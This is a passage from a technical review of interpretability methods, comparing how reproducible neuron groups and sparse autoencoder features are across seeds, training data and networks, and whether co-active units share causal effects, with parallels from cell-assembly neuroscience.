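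Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same kind of correction to a different quantity:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E[I])

The mutual information I measures how much knowing a unit's group in one run reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings, and E[I] is the average I for random groupings with the same group sizes. The six-unit example again scores −0.11.

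The ARI and AMI can differ widely when groups vary widely in size. Suppose one run finds a group of 100 units and ten groups of six. A second run finds the same large group but sorts the other 60 units into ten new groups of six, so that no two units from the same small group stay together. The ARI is 0.95, because the large group contains 4,950 pairs and the small ones only 150 in total. The AMI is 0.47. A method meant to find ensembles of six neurons could therefore have an ARI of 0.95 even if none of those ensembles reappeared in the second run.

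The grouping algorithm's own seed takes the least compute of the four to test. In the earlier five-unit example, Louvain could group S with A and B or with C and D, and the ARI between these two partitions is only 0.17. Consensus clustering uses such disagreements by running the algorithm many times, recording how often each pair of units is grouped together, and clustering those frequencies. A and B would be together in every run, while S would join them in some runs and join C and D in others, which identifies S as a shared unit.

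### Comparing two dictionaries

Dictionary features have no fixed order, so researchers have to match them before comparing two dictionaries. They compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other. They then either match each feature to its most similar counterpart or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

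Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.14. But 0.7 is still a loose standard, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the two features.

Different scores can give very different impressions of the same dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average similarity between each feature and its closest counterpart, the share of features whose closest counterpart is above 0.7, and the share that also have matching encoder directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend the average similarity after one-to-one matching, and report about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on a language model.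 This average could mean that every feature has a fairly close counterpart, or that 60% have a perfect one and 40% have one with a similarity of 0.5.

Matching can also miss agreement between groups of features. Suppose one dictionary has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The highest similarity between any two features is 0.67, so none of them match at 0.7. But both sets span exactly the same space. A measure of subspace overlap detects this:

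overlap = ‖P_a X_b‖² / ‖X_b‖²

Here X_b holds the directions from the second dictionary, and P_a projects them onto the r most important dimensions of the first set. The overlap in the example is 1. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace would give an overlap of about r/d, so a high overlap is informative only if r is much smaller than d.

### How much a dictionary depends on its seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only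 42% of features met this test. For dictionaries with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

On Pythia-160M, dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features when they were wider or had more active features per token, and a larger fraction when they were trained longer. On GPT-2, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped with each other more than TopK dictionaries did.

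Features without a counterpart were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each dictionary, that figure would be about 1%, so some features must recur much more reliably than others.

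Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature in one dictionary, they estimated a reappearance probability:

p = (other dictionaries with a decoder direction at similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

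On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Around 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The 38% in between must have reappeared in about 60% of them on average.

Unstable features tended to respond to the spelling of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and constructions, such as "so as to". When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the written descriptions of the features, it told stable from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

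### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how important unstable features are by masking a random selection of features, which means setting them to zero. They then rebuilt the activations from the rest and measured how much the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions got worse. Because unstable features are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, they masked four unstable features for every stable one. This removed about 1.6 times as many activations from unstable features as from stable ones, but masking stable features still did much more damage.

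This effect is an average, so it could hide rare features that matter greatly when active. Researchers looking for rare but dangerous behaviour would need to measure the damage on the tokens where the feature is active.

Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same underlying structure. Of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the unstable features effectively occupied 450 to 500 and the stable ones about 620. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one dictionary accounted well for the unstable features in others. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that training with different seeds often produces different directions within the same region, as in the three-dimensional example.

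A simulation showed that this can happen. It had 80 features in random directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared region is much larger than a plane. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would already capture 59% of the squared length of an average direction, so the overlap is convincing only for the first few dimensions. Better evidence that the region is distinctive is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one dictionary did almost as well on other dictionaries.

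Two dictionaries may produce different lists of neurons for an ensemble even when they describe the same region of the model's activity. Ablating that whole region would test its function more fairly than ablating a single feature from one seed's dictionary.

### How far the newer results revise the older ones

The gap between 42% and 75% exaggerates the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match. The dictionaries also come from different models, differ in width, and reconstruct different kinds of activations. Allowing several features to match the same counterpart makes little difference in either study.

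Gerasimov and colleagues trained 32,768-feature dictionaries on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, which allow a closer comparison. In layer 7, 57% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The stable share is higher than the 42% shared between two seeds, although the looser matching rule may explain some of the difference.

The newer results also show that wider dictionaries are not always less stable. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%. The effect of sparsity matched earlier results. In GPT-2, the unstable share rose from 5% with 32 active features per token to 12% with 80. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

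Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half of the features recur almost every time and that masking the unstable ones does little damage, which weakens the view that dictionaries are largely arbitrary. But a feature from a single dictionary may be missing from most others. Their largest model had two billion parameters, so they didn't test whether the low overlap on Llama 3 8B would improve under similar conditions.

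Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so they might respond to different things. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this in Pythia-70m by comparing the activity of matched features. With 64 active features per token, about 64% of features had a match in both of the other dictionaries. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Directions that match at 0.7 therefore usually represent the same feature, at least in this small model.

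With 256 active features per token, only 3% of features were stable. Most features in those dictionaries were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. A seemingly harmless setting can therefore make most of a dictionary irreproducible.

All three studies used the same data in the same order for every seed. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so the overlap between fully independent runs may be lower.

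These figures are also for single features, whereas the ensembles in the section on grouping dictionary features contain several. If each of five features had an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all five would reappear together only 24% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a group may consist mostly of stable features. To measure it, one could train several dictionaries, group the features of each, match features across dictionaries, and compare the groups.

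### Changing the training text

Using a different text corpus changes a dictionary more than using a different seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares TopK dictionaries with 12,288 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. One of the corpora is TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and the others consist largely of web text.

| Training texts of the two dictionaries | Features matched |
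|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText twice, with different seeds | 55% |

Some differences between dictionaries trained on different datasets are desirable. A dictionary trained on children's stories need not include a feature for legal citations, even if the model has one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active at a time. Under further conditions, including a suitable sparsity setting, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature learns approximately the features most common in its training text. Two dictionaries trained on different texts should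 therefore share the features that are common in both.

The test used two models that turn texts into embeddings. Dictionaries trained on five kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, depending on the pair. For PCA directions, most pairs shared none and no pair shared more than 15%. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 also had counterparts in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. These results are hard to explain if dictionaries are arbitrary, but they don't prove that atomic features exist, since common patterns in the texts could also produce similar features in different dictionaries.

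The missing features can be the ones a researcher needs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines a direction that controls whether a small Qwen chat model refuses a request. No small set of interpretable features from a dictionary trained on web text could reconstruct this direction. A dictionary trained on chat data represented it better and had more useful features for steering refusals. An ensemble involved in refusal could therefore be missing from a feature graph because the dictionary's training text contained too few refusals.

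The training text also affects how many features two dictionaries share when they differ only in their seed. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs on Pythia 2.8B. The pairs shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. Cho and colleagues suggest that dictionaries are less stable when trained on text unlike the model's own training data. But in other models, the model's own text gave no clear advantage over ordinary web text.

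The amount of data matters more for the features than for the reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller budgets gave nearly the same reconstruction quality, but many fewer of the same features:

| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Features shared with the reference, ReLU |
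|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures should be compared with the overlap between two dictionaries trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds, because even those wouldn't match completely. The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights differed. Different starting weights would probably reduce the overlap further.

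The corresponding test for a group of neurons is to repeat the whole search on new data. This is stricter than the test Shilov and colleagues use, which checks how well their existing neuron communities cover held-out prompts.

### Separately trained networks

If a network is trained again from different random weights, its neurons may take on different roles or the same roles in a different order. Researchers therefore compare neurons by their activity on the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they calculated

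excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with any neuron − best correlation with any random mixture of neurons)

The second term corrects for similarity between the layers as a whole. If a random mixture of neurons matches the original neuron as well as the best single neuron does, the models share information but not individual neurons. If a neuron's best correlation is 0.80 and the random mixtures reach 0.25, its excess is 0.55.

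Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2% of those in GPT-2 Small qualified. These neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, some responded when the previous token contained a comma, and others responded to medical text.

The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 5.7% of neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. More than 80% of the universal neurons remained universal at later points in training.

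They also report that ablating all the universal neurons, by setting them to zero, changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. The second result is surprising because it would mean that GPT-2 hardly needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons also tend to have large weights, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing universal neurons with equally influential neurons that are not universal would help separate the effect of universality from that of weight size.

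Two networks could compute the same things even if few of their neurons are universal, because they could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons. Groups might therefore recur where single neurons don't. Nandan and colleagues mention families of neurons as a subject for future work.

Comparing residual-stream directions between networks is even harder, because each network can use its own coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied dictionaries trained on one version of Pythia-70m to versions trained from other seeds. The reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation, but rotating the activations first almost restored normal quality. This suggests that the networks have similar internal structure in different coordinates. However, McCann also reports that decoder directions matched closely across networks without rotation,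 with an average similarity above 0.9. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because if the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the closest match should have a similarity of only about 0.2.

### The same cells over days

Researchers can't retrain a biological network, but they can record the same cells again later. The 99% agreement that Pompili and colleagues found between two halves of a recording comes from a single session. To compare sessions on different days, researchers have to recognise each cell again under the microscope and deal with cells that have gone silent.

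Pérez-Ortega, Alejandre-García and Yuste (2021), in *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles*, followed cells in the visual cortex of awake mice. For any two sessions, fewer than half of the cells were active in both. Some ensembles appeared in only one session, but others kept most of their cells for up to 46 days, the longest period studied.

An ensemble's measured stability over time depends on whether cells that have gone silent are counted. Suppose an ensemble has 20 cells, ten of which are still active a month later, and eight of those ten still fire together. The overlap is 80% of the cells that remained active, but 40% of the original group. Artificial networks avoid this problem because a trained model doesn't change unless someone trains it further.

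### Making dictionaries more stable

One way to get more stable features is to use a different type of autoencoder, usually at some cost in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2:

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 3% | 72% |
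| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 10% | 52% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, which restricts the possible solutions. The ranking may not hold in every setting. In a small simulation by Song and colleagues, TopK recovered the planted features much better than a standard L1 autoencoder (0.97 against 0.63), but they gave TopK the true number of active features.

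Archetypal dictionaries restrict the solutions more directly by tying each feature to typical examples calculated from the training data. Their developers tested them on vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on GPT-2's activations but couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

Another remedy is to pool features from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Collect the features of several dictionaries trained with different seeds.
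2. Remove near-duplicates, so that no two features have a similarity of 0.7 or more.
3. Keep the 16,384 features that reappear most often across the dictionaries.
4. Use them to start a new dictionary, and train it briefly on about two million tokens.

The new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on interpretability (0.85 against 0.82) and on sparse probing with one feature (0.67 against 0.66), and slightly lower on two ablation tests. A modest number of source dictionaries were enough to remove most unstable features. But during the final training, some features drifted back towards less stable directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling also favours common features, so it could discard a rare one that matters.

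Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and Lim and colleagues show that a single run contains much of the information about which features are stable. They trained a classifier to predict stability from six simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active and how similar it is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time. Features with close neighbours were more stable, though Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. A classifier trained on Pythia-70m also worked well on larger Pythia models. After they rescaled the statistics, it worked on GPT-2 too, though somewhat less well.

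### Why a stable group may have no function

It is easy to make a method stable without making it more accurate. For example, training every dictionary with the same seed and data would give almost perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Close matches between its dictionaries for different layers may therefore be partly due to the shared starting weights.

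PCA has the same problem. It uses no random seed, so it returns the same directions every time on the same data, but those directions mix overlapping assemblies.

A group can also be stable because its units respond to the same context, like the two units in the earlier example that are active only on computer code. Retraining the network wouldn't show whether such units work together, because the new network would learn from the same mixture of code and prose and could develop similar units.

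*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained vision networks share dimensions far more often than expected by chance, probably because of their architecture and the images themselves. Agreement between trained networks should therefore be compared with agreement between untrained ones. In trained networks, how widely a representation was shared correlated with how well it predicted activity in a visual area of the brain (0.74), but there was no such relationship in untrained networks (0.06).

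Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control by training dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still received high interpretability scores. Stability across dictionary seeds can therefore reveal a failure that interpretability scores miss. But it can't show whether the trained GPT-2 uses a stable feature, or whether several stable features work together. Testing this requires changing the units and measuring the effect on the output.

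## Whether units that fire together have the same effects

A unit's activity depends on its incoming connections, while its effect depends on its outgoing ones. Two units can therefore be active on the same inputs but change the output differently, or be active on different inputs but change it in the same way. Experiments on small image networks suggest that such mismatches are common. In the mouse visual cortex, however, cells that respond to the same stimulus seem to act together, probably because they excite one another.

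### How activity and effect come apart

Suppose the token "Paris" activates two neurons in one layer of a language model, one that raises the probability of "France" and one that raises the probability of a comma. Any co-activation score would link them, but ablating each one would damage different predictions. Neurons that fire together may even have opposite effects, as in the earlier example where some neurons raise the probability of rare words and others lower it.

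If two neurons are copies of each other, they fire together and have the same effect, but ablating one may change almost nothing because the other still produces that effect. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

Units can also have similar effects without being active in the same contexts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a group of seven "consensus" neurons in a language model, each active on 79 to 91% of tokens. Another neuron is active in different contexts but pushes the output in nearly the same direction as the group's average (a cosine similarity of 0.84). One of the seven pushes in a direction almost at right angles to the other six, although all seven are active so often that it must be active together with each of the others on at least 60% of tokens.

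*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) puts the relationship between activity and effect into a formula for dictionary features. Let h_j be the activity of feature j and E the average over tokens. The paper measures co-activation as

ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

Now suppose that removing a feature changes the output in proportion to its activity, and always in the same direction. The similarity between the effects of removing each feature is then

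causal similarity = ρ × (cosine similarity of the two output directions)

Co-activation therefore sets only an upper limit on the magnitude of the causal similarity. Two features with a co-activation of 0.9 can have a causal similarity anywhere from −0.9 to 0.9. Two features that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0 even if they push the output in the same direction, because the measure compares effects token by token. To find units that have the same effect in different contexts, one has to compare their output directions alone. In a real network, a feature's effect also varies with the context, so the limit is only approximate.

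### Clustering by causes and by effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether the two kinds of similarity lead to the same groups. They call a measure "upstream" if it compares what drives two units and "downstream" if it compares what the units change. They used two measures of each kind, taking the absolute value of an average over test images:

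| Kind | Measure | Quantity averaged for units i and j |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Covariance | (h_i − h̄_i)(h_j − h̄_j) |
| Upstream | Input sensitivity | Σ_p (∂h_i/∂x_p)(∂h_j/∂x_p) |
| Downstream | Output sensitivity | Σ_o (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j) |
| Downstream | Loss Hessian | ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j |

Here h_i is the activity of unit i, x_p is one pixel of the image, y_o is one of the network's outputs and L is the training loss. Input sensitivity is high if the same small changes to an image affect both units. Output sensitivity is high if small changes to either unit affect the same outputs. The loss Hessian measures how much the importance of one unit depends on the activity of the other. Each measure also has a version normalised by √(S_ii S_jj), just as correlation is normalised covariance, which makes eight measures in total.

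Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in their random seed and in the type and strength of regularisation, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on particular weights or units. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, leaving 249, and added 500 untrained networks for comparison. In each layer, they grouped the units by maximising the modularity score for each of the eight measures.

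They had expected the measures to give broadly similar groups. The upstream measures largely agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. Knowing which units responded to similar inputs was little help in predicting which units had similar effects.

The untrained networks help explain this. In the second hidden layer, each output is a weighted sum of the units, so output sensitivity depends only on the layer's outgoing weights. Covariance depends on the images and the incoming weights. In an untrained network, the incoming and outgoing weights are independent random numbers, so there is no reason for the two groupings to match. Lange and colleagues found that training narrowed the gap only slightly.

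Other results may partly reflect the measures themselves. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures existed before training, so that part can't be evidence of learned functions, though agreement among the upstream measures appeared only after training. All the measures also ignore signs, so two units that push the output in opposite directions count as similar.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that recognising digits may not divide into separate sub-tasks. The causes and effects of unit activity might align better in a network trained on a task with clearer parts. They expect the mismatch to hold more widely, but their experiments don't test this.

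### Why dropout raises modularity

Lange and colleagues also found that a high modularity score can come from redundancy. Dropout, which silences a random share of units at each training step, raised modularity more than any other type of regularisation they tried, while the number of groups hardly changed. They had expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units.

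Their explanation is that dropout rewards a network for keeping copies of units. If dropout silences each unit half the time, information held by one unit is missing half the time, but information held by four copies is missing only 6% of the time. The copies have similar activity, which makes the groups stand out more.

For example, eight units in two groups of four, with correlations of 0.3 within groups and 0.1 between them, have a modularity score of 0.19. If the units in each group become near-copies, with a correlation of 0.9, the score rises to 0.37, although the groups are the same and the network has no new functions. A network can therefore look more modular only because more of its units are redundant.

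### Ablating clusters of neurons

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effects of clusters by ablating them. They applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, using two kinds of graph. One linked neurons by the absolute size of the weights between them, and the other by the squared correlation between the ranks of their activations. With each kind, they clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, and they split the whole-network clusters by layer because these could span several. They then compared the drop in accuracy from ablating each cluster with the drops from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

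They summarise the comparison in two ways. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many clusters rank near the top of their 20 groups:

Fisher statistic = average of −ln(p)

Here p is a cluster's rank as a fraction, from 0.025 if it does more damage than all 19 random groups to 0.975 if it does less than all of them. Random clusters would average 0.98. The effect measure compares the size of the damage:

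effect measure = average of 2x/(x + μ)

where x is the damage from ablating a cluster and μ is the average for its random groups. A value of 1 means equal damage, and a value of 1.2 corresponds to about 50% more damage than random groups do.

The two summaries can lead to different conclusions because the Fisher statistic gives much more weight to top ranks than to bottom ones. A cluster ranked first contributes 3.69 to the average, and one ranked last contributes 0.03. If half the clusters ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86, even though the typical cluster would be no more important than a random group.

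The results for each network cover all four ways of making the clusters:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy drop, Fisher statistic | Accuracy drop, effect measure | Range across classes, effect measure | Response to one image, effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.65–0.70 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.93–1.00 |
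| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 | 0.87–1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.04–1.08 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 | Not reported |

The Fisher statistic for the accuracy drop was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, so every method found more clusters of high importance than chance would produce. But the effect measure was above 1 in only seven of the 20. So in most cases, clustering found some very important groups alongside many that mattered less than random ones.

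Differences in redundancy could produce this mixture. Suppose a layer of 16 neurons has four functions, each with its own cluster of four neurons. If the neurons in a cluster are copies and any one of them is enough, ablating the cluster destroys its function, but only four of the 1,820 groups of four neurons would destroy any function. If a function instead needs all four of its neurons, ablating a cluster destroys one function, while ablating a random group destroys nearly three on average. Compared with random groups, the same correct clusters would look very important in the first case and unimportant in the second.

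The last two columns show the range across classes, which is the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy drop for any class, such as cats or trucks. If the neurons in a cluster worked together on particular classes, this range should be larger than for random groups. It was smaller on average in all 20 combinations. In VGG-16, the clusters had a smaller range even though they did more damage than random groups, so the range is not smaller just because clusters did less damage.

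For the last column, Hod and colleagues generated an image that excited each cluster as strongly as possible. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, clusters based on correlations responded about twice as strongly as random groups. Part of this difference comes from the method, since neurons with correlated activity should be easier to excite with one image. Clusters based on weights avoid this problem, but in most networks they responded only slightly more strongly than random groups.

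Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters were coherent in the input features they responded to, but not in the classes they affected. This fits the mismatch that Lange and colleagues found. Hod and colleagues' result doesn't rule out shared effects, because a group could have a specific function that serves many classes, such as detecting edges.

### Neuron overlap across language tasks

In a more recent study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) started from the effects of units rather than their activity. They asked whether tasks that use the same brain network in humans also use the same neurons in a model. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning, nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

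Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one important detail, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron, Han and colleagues computed

attribution = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the altered prompt) × gradient

where the gradient is the effect of a small change in the neuron's activity on the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the changed detail and also influences the answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or about 2,300 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

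Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random selections would share at most about 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more important neurons than expected by chance.

Han and colleagues then gave the selected neurons the activity they would have on the altered prompt and measured how much this reduced accuracy on the other tasks:

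| Source of the neurons | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a stronger control than ablating random neurons, because the ablated neurons are known to matter for at least one task. The average drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning accounts for two thirds of the within-domain pairs, and some of its tasks are very similar, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the within-domain average to about 19%, still far above the 2.5% across domains.

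Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, so the shared neurons might simply respond to vocabulary. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well each grouping matched the four domains. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with sentence embeddings, 0.36 with word vectors, 0.12 with shared vocabulary, and 0.04 with the input embeddings of one of the tested models.

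They also used regression to check whether tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. Tasks in the same domain did share more, whichever similarity measure the regression included. Without controlling for similarity, the difference was at least 0.68 standard deviations in every model. It was 0.14 after controlling for similarity with sentence embeddings and 0.38 to 0.47 with the other measures, so similar meaning seems to account for much of the extra overlap.

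The control also compares only the prompts, not the answers. Attribution depends on the model's preference between two answers, and several social tasks have emotions as answers while most arithmetic tasks have numbers. Neurons that help choose between emotion words could therefore appear in several social tasks even if those tasks require different reasoning. Tasks with the same possible answers but different kinds of reasoning would give a better test.

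Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which could do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The domains were much less distinct, and when they left out the language tasks, the remaining pattern was barely significant. This makes it less likely that the method would find the four domains in every model that can read the prompts. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a reasoning pair, so there was little task-related processing for attribution to find.

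The study shows that neurons with large effects on one task tend to affect related tasks. It doesn't show that co-activation would find the same neurons, because a neuron that is active throughout a task but barely influences the answer would have a low attribution.

### Reader neurons

Some neuroscientists propose defining a cell assembly by its effects. In this view, which Pompili and colleagues attribute to Buzsáki, a group of cells is an assembly only if some downstream "reader" neuron responds to it. This definition doesn't require knowing what the group represents, which makes it useful in brain areas where activity has no obvious link to a stimulus or movement.

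Pompili and colleagues looked for readers in four rats, recording from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which send signals to each other. They identified candidate assemblies in each area during sleep, then checked whether neurons in the other area fired 10 to 30 milliseconds later, about as long as a signal takes to travel between the two. They found 347 pairs of a prefrontal assembly and an amygdala reader, and 502 pairs of an amygdala assembly and a prefrontal reader. Both counts were far higher than in shuffled recordings.

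A neuron could pass this test by responding to just one or two members of an assembly. Pompili and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only moments when the most influential members were silent, and the reader neurons still responded. They also trained a model on spikes that members fired outside assembly activations and used it to predict the response to the whole assembly. The actual response was larger than the sum of the individual effects, especially after about 20 milliseconds.

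Readers also responded more strongly to their own assembly than to others that shared at least a quarter of its members. But an incomplete assembly could still produce a strong response, because a reader's response rose steeply once enough members had fired.

These results concern a different kind of joint function from the one Lange and colleagues measured. When the members of an assembly fire together, they have an effect that their separate contributions don't explain, even if each member has a different effect when it fires alone. Ablating one neuron at a time could miss or misrepresent this joint effect, especially if the reader can respond when only some of the members fire.

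Learning changed the connections between assemblies and readers. After rats learned to fear a stimulus, more prefrontal readers changed their response to amygdala assemblies than after a control session. After the rats unlearned the fear, more amygdala readers changed their response to prefrontal assemblies. In each case, the opposite direction did not differ significantly from the control. This fits earlier evidence that the amygdala sends fear signals to the prefrontal cortex, which later helps to suppress them. The evidence for unlearning is weaker (p = 0.03, compared with 0.002 for learning). Also, finding a significant change in only one direction doesn't prove that the two directions differ.

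Pompili and colleagues did not activate the assemblies, so a third brain area could be driving both an assembly and its apparent reader, as it could for the lags between areas in the mouse recordings. The larger response to joint firing might also come from moments when both areas are unusually excitable. The short time window makes a slow change in excitability an unlikely explanation, but a brief signal from elsewhere could still explain the response.

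### Activating an ensemble with light

Optogenetics allows a more direct test. Researchers make neurons sensitive to light and then activate chosen cells in a living animal with a laser. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) did this in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to lick when they saw one striped pattern (the "Go" stimulus) but not when they saw another at right angles to it.

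The researchers first recorded the cells' activity and grouped the moments when similar sets of cells were active. The Go ensemble had about 14 cells on average. They then used a statistical model of joint activity to identify "pattern completion" cells, which were closely linked to the rest of the ensemble and so might activate all of it.

In the first experiment, they showed the Go stimulus while activating 6 to 13 cells outside the Go ensemble. Performance, measured as the rate of correct licks minus the rate of incorrect ones, fell from 81.5% to 66.8%. The Go ensemble also became much less active. This shows that unrelated activity can interfere with the task. It doesn't show that the task requires the Go ensemble, because the extra activity might have disturbed vision in other ways.

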